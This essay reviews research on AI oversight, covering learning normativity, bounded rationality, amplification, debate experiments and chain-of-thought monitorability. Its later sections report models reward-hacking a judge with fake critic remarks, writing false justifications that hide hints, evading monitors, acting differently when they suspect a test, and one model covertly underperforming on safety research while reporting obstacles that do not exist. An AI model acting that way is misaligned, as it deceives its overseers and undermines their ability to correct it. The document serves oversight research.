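Abram Demski, who developed bounded inductive rationality with Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, would rather leave every standard open to correction. *Normativity* (abramdemski, 2020) starts from the question of what someone should do. The answer depends on their goals and beliefs, including their beliefs about their goals, since people are unsure what their goals are. People are also unsure how to turn all of this into a decision, and no matter how many considerations they add, they can still reasonably doubt how to use them. Demski wants a system to learn at all of these levels, and calls everything it would have to learn "normativity".

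Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed Demski's research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, as academic referees would. They explain that the agenda treats all feedback as fallible. Its main comparison is with English, which people learn even though nobody knows all the rules and the rules people can state don't quite match how they speak. A system should likewise be able to learn without a perfect example to copy, and to decide that a whole type of feedback is unreliable. People can correct its answers, how it reached them, and how it uses their corrections.

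In the transit example, someone might tell the model that it picked the wrong design. They might accept the design but object that the model took its evening waiting times from a holiday timetable. Or they might reject one of its standards, such as counting a minute's delay equally for a commuter with a car and a night cleaner without one. The model could also start to treat the person as less reliable, for instance if their corrections about waiting times usually reflected only their own route to work.

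Demski sees logical induction as progress because it doesn't hold a reasoner strictly to Bayes' rule and gives some guidance to one with limited time. The right foundation for good reasoning might be logical induction or a theory one level up from it. He would like a framework that works before anyone knows which, and that would "get out of the way" if someone found a real foundation.

Demski wants a level that oversees itself, so that this framework doesn't need another one above it. He compares this to adding one to ℵ₀, the smallest infinite cardinal number, which gives ℵ₀ again. A commenter, Bunthut, saw a tension in this, because any formal system needs some assumptions it can't revise, but a system that could revise everything would have nothing to keep it rational.

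Demski replied that a programmable computer also has a fixed structure, yet this hardly restricts what programs it can run. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program. It can learn a huge variety of patterns, but it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between programs. He is aiming for something between the two, a fixed way of learning that could still learn any particular way of choosing hypotheses.

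No such system exists yet, and Jérémy and colleagues weren't satisfied with any of the suggestions for building one. A system that learns what people really mean by their feedback has to learn this from more feedback, which has the same flaws. A principle that applies at every level, such as preferring simple explanations, doesn't settle who corrects how the system applies it. And a level that corrects itself depends heavily on where it starts, so two such systems might not reach the same conclusions. They accepted that a research agenda doesn't have to solve these problems, and they were hopeful about the work.

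Open standards make a judge's task harder. A fixed theory gives the critic a text to quote and the judge a definite question to answer. If the rules are open to revision, a dishonest model that has broken one can always reply that the rule is wrong. The judge could prevent this by ruling on each step under the current rules and considering changes to the rules separately. A favorable ruling would then mean that the reasoning met the standard people held at the time, and later corrections to that standard might overturn the ruling.

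### Deciding how to decide

Applying any standard takes time, and deciding how much time to spend can lead to a regress, which Thorstad (2022) describes in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. You could first choose how to think about the question, and before that, you could choose how to make that choice. The reason for adding the first extra decision applies equally to the next, so the series has no obvious end.

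Some theorists have tried to define the decision at the limit of this series. Thorstad warns that there may be no rational choice at that limit. In one result he cites, a solution exists only for a way of thinking that recommends the same action whatever the facts are. A problem with infinitely many layers also doesn't look much like one that a person with limited time would face.

A judge can start the same series of questions by asking whether an alleged departure is worth spending an hour on, and then whether that question is worth ten minutes. The theory was supposed to help a limited reasoner with such questions, but applying it also takes time.

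The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for a choice that is good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps, because someone who settles still has to set a target, decide in what order to look at the options, and know when to change the target. People often deliberate about all of these.

A more promising reply relies on Thorstad's observation that each further level takes much more thought and soon adds very little. Suppose ruling on a departure prevents $1,000 of errors on average, choosing carefully which departures to hear prevents another $100, and reviewing that choice prevents another $10. If each takes $50 worth of the judge's time, the judge should do the first two and skip the third.

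This can be the right place to stop even if the judge has never done the calculation. Thorstad makes clear that the series describes the problem people face and doesn't imply that they have to think it through. So a judge can rule well without first justifying how they rule. But an overseer who wanted proof that the judge had stopped in the right place would have to start the series again.

Demski is willing to accept an endless series, but he describes it as a series of levels of uncertainty, all of which people have to manage. He doesn't expect them to give feedback at every level. A system could learn habits of thought at a few levels and apply them at others. People could stop teaching it once its uncertainty about how to reason was close enough to their own.

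### A bad choice from good deliberation

Thorstad's other paradox is about choices that look irrational even though the person made them rationally. A traveler who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, but it could lead her to pass over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind.

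On Herbert Simon's definition, the booking is rational because appropriate deliberation produced it. Thorstad argues against this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Experiments suggest that people notice the risk of a mistake, since they take longer and feel less sure than with similar puzzles that contain no trap. They also have good reason not to check every quick answer, because checking takes effort and quick answers are often right. Any sensible policy about when to check will therefore miss some mistakes. If the answer of 10 cents is one of them, Simon's approach implies that giving it was not irrational.

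Thorstad also rejects the idea that any good-enough choice is rational, because a home-seller who turned down a higher price that involved no extra risk or delay could then count as rational. On his own view, level separation, people should separately assess a choice, the deliberation behind it and the policy on when to deliberate, asking whether each was the best available. For example, the effort of searching counts against a way of looking for hotels, but not against the hotel itself. The direct reading of Gertrude's and Loeb's cases likewise assesses a belief separately from the deliberation behind it.

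If Thorstad is right, a judge who finds no departures from the theory has certified only the deliberation. Suppose the theory allows a model to save time by dropping every design that is over budget. The model drops design C, which is 1 per cent over budget but would carry twice as many passengers as A, and then recommends A. A critic who can only allege departures from the theory cannot object to this.

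The judge should therefore also let the critic argue that another answer is better, and rule on that separately. This works for design C because the judge can understand the comparison. When the judge can't compare the answers, it can rule only on the deliberation. That ruling is still some evidence for the answer if reasoning that follows the theory usually leads to good answers.

How strong this evidence is depends on the circumstances. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* discusses Thorstad's work on inquiry, including his view that whether a mental shortcut is rational depends on the environment in which people use it. The hotel search might seem less rational if the booking site were trying to make money from people who search that way. A model could exploit a judge's shortcuts too. If the judge dismissed every complaint that the critic couldn't prove within an hour, a model trained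 to win might learn to put its mistakes in steps that take two hours to check.

### A theory of when to defer

Christiano doubts that amplification needs a theory of decision-making. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he wrote that a successful system must be able to defer that kind of thinking "to have any chance". He recommended working instead on something more like metaphilosophy and deference.

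Dai asked whether people should develop a theory of value for the overseer, or whether the amplified system would develop one itself before trying to learn the user's values, or improvise without one. Christiano expected it to improvise. He compared it to people, who have informal ideas about what they value, make them more precise over time, and do as well as they can in the meantime. For example, the system might note that in a certain kind of situation the user mostly cares about one thing, but that this could change if the decision had some further effect.

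Dai worried that a system might later change such ideas for the worse and not realise it. Christiano said the system could admit ignorance or pass the question on. Dai objected that it would have to know when to do so, and that an overseer who improvises has no theory of where the improvisation will fail. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes might be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. He argued that a system would already have to avoid catastrophic overconfidence to behave reasonably even in the short run. This doesn't fully answer Dai, because a system could behave reasonably on questions that people can check and still be overconfident about the rest.

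Christiano's position suggests showing the judge a different kind of theory, with rules about when a model should answer, say that it doesn't know, or ask. In the transit example, the critic might point out that the model decided for itself that six minutes of an office worker's time matter more than six minutes of a night cleaner's. The judge could rule that the model should have asked the user, without knowing the right answer or accepting any theory of how to compare people's time. This is easier to certify than the whole argument for a transit design. But the user would still have to answer the question, and these rules don't help anyone judge whether the user reasoned well.

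## What have experiments with decomposition and weak judges found?

Researchers have tested ways to help a judge that are simpler than a theory of reasoning, such as splitting the question into parts or adding a critic who attacks the answer. They usually choose questions whose answers they already know, since otherwise they couldn't easily tell whether the help worked. Christiano designed amplification for questions that nobody can check this way, so even a clear success in these experiments supports amplification only indirectly.

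### Five puzzles with a ready-made split

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model received a list that maps each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and had to compute where a given number ends up after applying the mapping up to 64 times. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The other three were finding the root of a tree, working out a variable's value from a chain of 64 assignments, and adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern.

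A program, rather than a human, split the questions. For example, to find where 64 steps lead, it could ask where 32 steps lead, and then where another 32 lead from there. Six halvings reduce the question to a single step, which can be looked up in the list. The program never saw the whole list, so it worked under a restriction like the low-bandwidth overseer's.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. So amplification can work without an outside score, even though the answers it learns from keep changing as the model improves.

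The experiment tested whether the model's answers were correct. It didn't test whether people can split real-world tasks, which Wei Dai doubted. A programmer had worked out the splits in advance, so nobody had to certify them. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model reached it by halving the problem.

### Models that write their own splits

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had a model split the claims into parts. They tried to train the two players of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct, and Alice, the prover, had to split that claim. The debate ended when a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, ruled on the last part in place of a human judge.

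Both players started as copies of a small model with one billion parameters. Over as many as 100 rounds, Bob was trained to bring his probabilities closer to the stronger model's rulings, and Alice was trained on rewards every fifth round. Neither made clear progress. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days.

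A transcript from the three-billion version gives some idea of what went wrong. Alice's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Bob could read the passage, but his estimates stayed near 0.5, which is what someone with no information would give.

Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by small adjustments can learn. They argue that scale isn't the only cause, but experiments with models this small can't settle that. They also changed the published protocol, in which Bob loses whatever Alice gains, by training Bob only to match the rulings. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws in them, so we can learn little from the failure about obfuscated arguments.

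The training never directly rewarded Alice for breaking a claim into parts that together support it. If she splits a claim about a character's motives into irrelevant claims about the weather, the judge can rule correctly on those claims and still learn nothing about the motives. To establish that the reasoning is sound, someone also has to certify the link between each claim and its parts. Guan and Hou propose measuring how well claims and their parts fit together before anyone trains the players again.

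### One adviser or two

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the main experiments of 2023 and 2024, which used both people and models as judges. When the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In consultancies with people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

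This comparison favors debate, because a model that has to defend a wrong answer is a worse adviser than one that can choose which answer to defend. In several of the experiments, the debaters could also read a text that the judge couldn't see, and some of the benefit came from their quoting it. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, judging a debate wasn't consistently more accurate than answering the question without one.

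Early training results were also modest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after models practised debating themselves. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate can overcome a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged one debate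 and chose between the statements before and after reading it.

In the main experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent under debate. Under consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. Debate therefore helped, but its judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended not far above it. An overseer with that accuracy would still reward many wrong answers.

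A weighted vote among several people did better, going from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also asked whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, a person who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily account for the rise.

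Debate did not help model judges as reliably as it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. Both results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with models, so one or two such results could be flukes. These judges could also answer most of the questions correctly without the debate, so the experiments also tested whether a false argument could make them abandon a correct answer.

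Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. These results count against plans to improve verdicts by consulting more copies of the same model.

These experiments measure whether the judge ends up with a true answer. A judge can move from a false belief to a true one because an argument was sound or because it was well written, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

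### One objection, and a judge who checks it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account of when a critic helps. A strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Under consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, whereas consultants in many earlier experiments sometimes had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen.

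They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60 of 100 solutions were correct, a judge who accepted all 100 would be right 60 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

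| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, under consultancy and under debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
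| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% and 53% |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from no effect. In all five pairings the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't explain why debate helped in only some of them. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In those pairings, judges came within three points of the critic's own score. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken.

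*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky and colleagues about the work, gives an example of each outcome. In the successful one, a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave the case n = 3, s = 3, where the total can't be less than 5, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

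In the failure, the program gave correct results for every n from 1 upwards but printed 4 when n was 0. The critic mentioned the n = 0 case. The judge had the information it needed but didn't look at the program. It drew up a table of checks, referred in the row for n = 0 to a special rule that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time, and their scores didn't measurably change. A second consultant didn't have the same effect on the programming problems, which suggests that the judge gained from criticism and not just from more text.

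The improvement came mainly from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, they accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is useful for training, because a model that is rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In every pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. The size of the effect also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under simpler instructions, the first gain in the table shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

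A single critique also works unusually well on programs, because one failing input proves that a program is wrong. But if a critic correctly points out that the case for transit design A relies on too high a forecast of evening passengers, and the judge confirms it, design A could still be the better choice. The judge would then know that the argument is flawed, but not whether the answer is true.

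Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of question. The audit would use a small sample of those questions with known answers to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge really checks. That would be evidence about the method as a whole, but nobody has such a sample for many of the questions that matter most to amplification.

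### Right answers after bad steps

Mathematics should be a good place to test whether a judge can certify an argument, because it has an agreed standard of proof, but most experiments grade only the final answer. When Elasky and colleagues tried debate on mathematics problems, models often reached the right answer after steps that made no sense. The researchers suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the same thing happened.

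A critic can refute the argument in such a solution by exposing a nonsensical step, but the judge should still accept the answer. Elasky and colleagues concluded that finding fault with the steps couldn't establish whether the answer was wrong, so debate was no longer useful for supervising final answers. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports gains in mathematics as well as in code and logic for the three more capable pairings. Judging answers more accurately wouldn't by itself mean that the judge had assessed the reasoning.

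Process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps of reasoning as well as the final answer, would address this directly. Elasky and colleagues plan something similar, in which a judge marks a solution against a list of specific requirements, each a small claim that somebody can check. The judge would then test soundness, at least as far as the list captures it, but the marks wouldn't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

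### Training against the judge

A judge that does well on the arguments models produce today may do badly on those they produce after months of training to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

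In the simplest version, Alice solved a problem and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. Her reward was the share of eight separate verdicts in her favor. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge decided, and his reward was the remaining share. The same model played Alice and Bob. A third version rewarded Alice directly for being right. In the other two, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure results.

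Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. She had learned to earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. She claimed that problems were flawed and inserted fake remarks from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

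With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy. At its highest point it was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when she trained on the true answers. Bob therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues consider this gain less important than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse. Without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

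In early trials the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also keep him from explaining a subtle mistake. They think that players trained by debate will normally learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them. They also mention similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy rose even as Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

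Bob's instructions made little difference to any of this. One version told him to confirm correct solutions and the other to find the strongest case against Alice, but after training he nitpicked equally in both. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to be getting the problem wrong, but training taught her to solve the problems anyway because that was the easier way to win. This is only mildly reassuring, because an instruction is much easier to override than a goal that a model has learned.

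Kenton and colleagues ran another test that bears on whether a judge can come to know what a model knows. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, he learned to do it well. When they then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, he improved only slowly. So Bob could learn to tell whether a solution was right and still struggle to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

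The critic may not need much training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many attempts and picking those the judge rated highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 a question. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this, but picking the best critiques instead of ordinary ones produced no clear further gain.

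Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate did no better than the version without Bob when Bob was a fixed model that didn't train alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of a few dozen solutions to a single question can't teach Alice a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Countering such tricks may require a critic that keeps learning. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of its method, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critiques.

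### More rounds or more agreement

Debate theory relies on several rounds, but the experiments give mixed support for going beyond the first critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from later speeches. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply from Alice raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean, where giving the model more time to think worked better than debate.

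Kenton and colleagues found that adding a reply didn't help with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. With this weaker judge, the reply helped, and Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the usual judge and a single critique. Bob invented quotations and Alice answered in capital letters, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

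That may be the closest any of these experiments comes to an overseer who depends entirely on other people's arguments. It suggests the value of extra rounds would be easy to miss in tests where the judge can do much of the work alone. But even the weakened judge ruled only on whether a final answer was right, and none of these debates had anything like the four levels of the transit example.

Advisers can also try to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3 per cent with the weakest judge, but made them 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with two stronger judges. A weak judge may find one agreed chain of steps easier to follow than two opposing arguments.

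These figures come from a single pair of advisers. The approach also loses the protection that an opponent is supposed to provide, because two advisers who make the same mistake will agree, leaving the judge no dispute to check.

### What laboratories do now

Developers already use models as judges. According to Elasky and colleagues, training for tasks that no program can grade, such as creative writing, relies heavily on labels from human experts, ratings from models, or both. In a post accompanying the Google DeepMind paper, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton write that they expect more of this, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), far more than a person can read quickly. They expect developers to use today's models to reward the next generation, with debate to make those rewards more accurate.

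People would then design the rules of the debate, audit some of the results and revise the rules. They would be judging whether a training method can be trusted, rather than judging answers as the overseer in Christiano's proposal does. Evidence about the method may not hold for stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. In that study, debate did best for a given difference in skill between overseer and model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

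Brown-Cohen and Kenton present debate training as research and don't claim that Google has used it for a released model. They would use Bob only during training and give users just Alice's first answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suggest sometimes running the full debate after training to catch bad behaviour, but warn that this only works if both models are trying to win, since already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

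They next aim to train on tasks without definite answers, such as open-ended research. To measure success, they suggest treating a more powerful model's answers as correct while smaller models debate and judge. This would test whether debate brings a weak judge's answers closer to the stronger model's. However, if the judge and the stronger model shared a false belief, a debater who corrected the judge would lower the score.

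## Does the reasoning a model shows produce its answer?

A model might recommend transit design A because the question listed it first, then defend the choice with correct arithmetic about speeds and waiting times. If the question had listed design B first, the model would have recommended B. Although the argument justifies the answer, it has almost no faithfulness, which is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning that produced its answer.

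A judge can sometimes check an answer without knowing whether the reasoning shown produced it. Ramanujan couldn't explain where his continued fraction came from, but anyone can add up the house numbers on either side of number 204 and see that the totals match. Similarly, a proof that a computer has checked is just as good if the model found it by luck.

How a model reached an answer matters when the judge treats that answer as a reason to trust the next. Suppose two models have each advised 100 cities and recommended the better design in 95. One compares ridership. The other picks whichever design is listed first and then writes the best case for it, which worked because planners usually listed the better design first. If the next city lists its designs alphabetically, the model that compares ridership should still be right about 95 per cent of the time, and the other about half the time.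 The judge could not have predicted this difference from the models' records or past arguments.

### Hints that models leave out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

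The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and left out their use of the hints. This setup is closer to the overseer's situation, because training rewards whatever the judge approves.

Despite the low percentages, the rest of the reasoning may still have helped produce the answers. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint in favour of design B might lead a model to recalculate evening waiting times, and the result might then lead it to choose B. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. If that were true of a model that mentions the hint in 25 cases out of 100, more than 62 of its explanations would count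 as faithful on at least one measure.

Even so, a judge would want to know about the hint, since the model would have answered differently without it. The experimenters knew to look for the hint because they had planted it. An ordinary judge can ask the question again with the designs in the opposite order, but this kind of test detects only the influences that somebody thinks to vary.

### What a monitor can catch

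For many safety purposes, the text only needs to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, even if both omit most of the computation behind their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing laboratories, describes such monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

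OpenAI proposed a way to measure monitorability in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test:

- Researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can detect the effect on the reasoning.
- They give the model problems with known solution methods and check whether it used a valid one.
- They ask the monitor to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

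The paper's score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or 0. One that flags 80 of 100 bad cases and clears 90 of 100 good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But the chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw the actions without the full chain of thought, and 51 per cent when it saw both.

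OpenAI published this result without explaining the drop or saying how many records it covered. The reviewer may have accepted a plausible excuse. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, which UK AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps monitors catch problems they would miss from the actions alone, so the effect depends on the case.

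### What laboratories report about their newest models

In early 2026, there was good evidence that models couldn't easily control what they wrote while reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities gave models more than 14,000 tasks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Most models complied less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. It therefore seems unlikely that such models could keep a plan out of their reasoning.

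This evidence no longer holds for OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the rate of control at 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. Astra sometimes succeeds in tests that push models to evade monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra's successor is better at evading monitoring in some tests.

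OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret when a model also reveals less about what it is doing. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought alone.

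OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions on safety research tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 per cent on the others.

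In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed Astra underperforming, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it. Marcus Williams, who discussed the results for OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought Astra might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. Either way, a judge would not have found the reason for the poor work in the text.

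Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI looked for this suspicion in what six models wrote. Exame reports that, depending on the model, it appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures cover only suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI made this limitation more prominent when it revised the part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on models that reason about how people will grade or monitor them. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, a judge can't assume it will behave as well in real use.

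### Why the text may become less informative

When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the reasoning that produces the answer. If it doesn't need to write them out, the steps it shows may not be how it got the answer. Similarly, a person who needs paper to multiply large numbers has to write down the intermediate results, but someone who can multiply them mentally could write anything.

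Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, therefore measured how well OpenAI's models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when the underlying model was better at predicting text, and some changes to its design also helped. Training by reward and training on text written by other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

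The earlier study had found that reward training on problems whose answers a program could check reduced control more than tenfold. The effect probably depends on the kind of training. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no more successful at avoiding monitors.

Distillation in iterated amplification is meant to train a model to answer without needing to write out the intermediate steps. If it succeeds, any explanation the model gives may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

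Design changes could have a similar effect. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which gives companies a financial incentive to use the stronger one.

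### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can avoid one cause of misleading chains of thought by not rewarding models for writing them. If a grader reads the chain of thought and penalises any mention of cheating, a model can get a higher reward by cheating less or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it.

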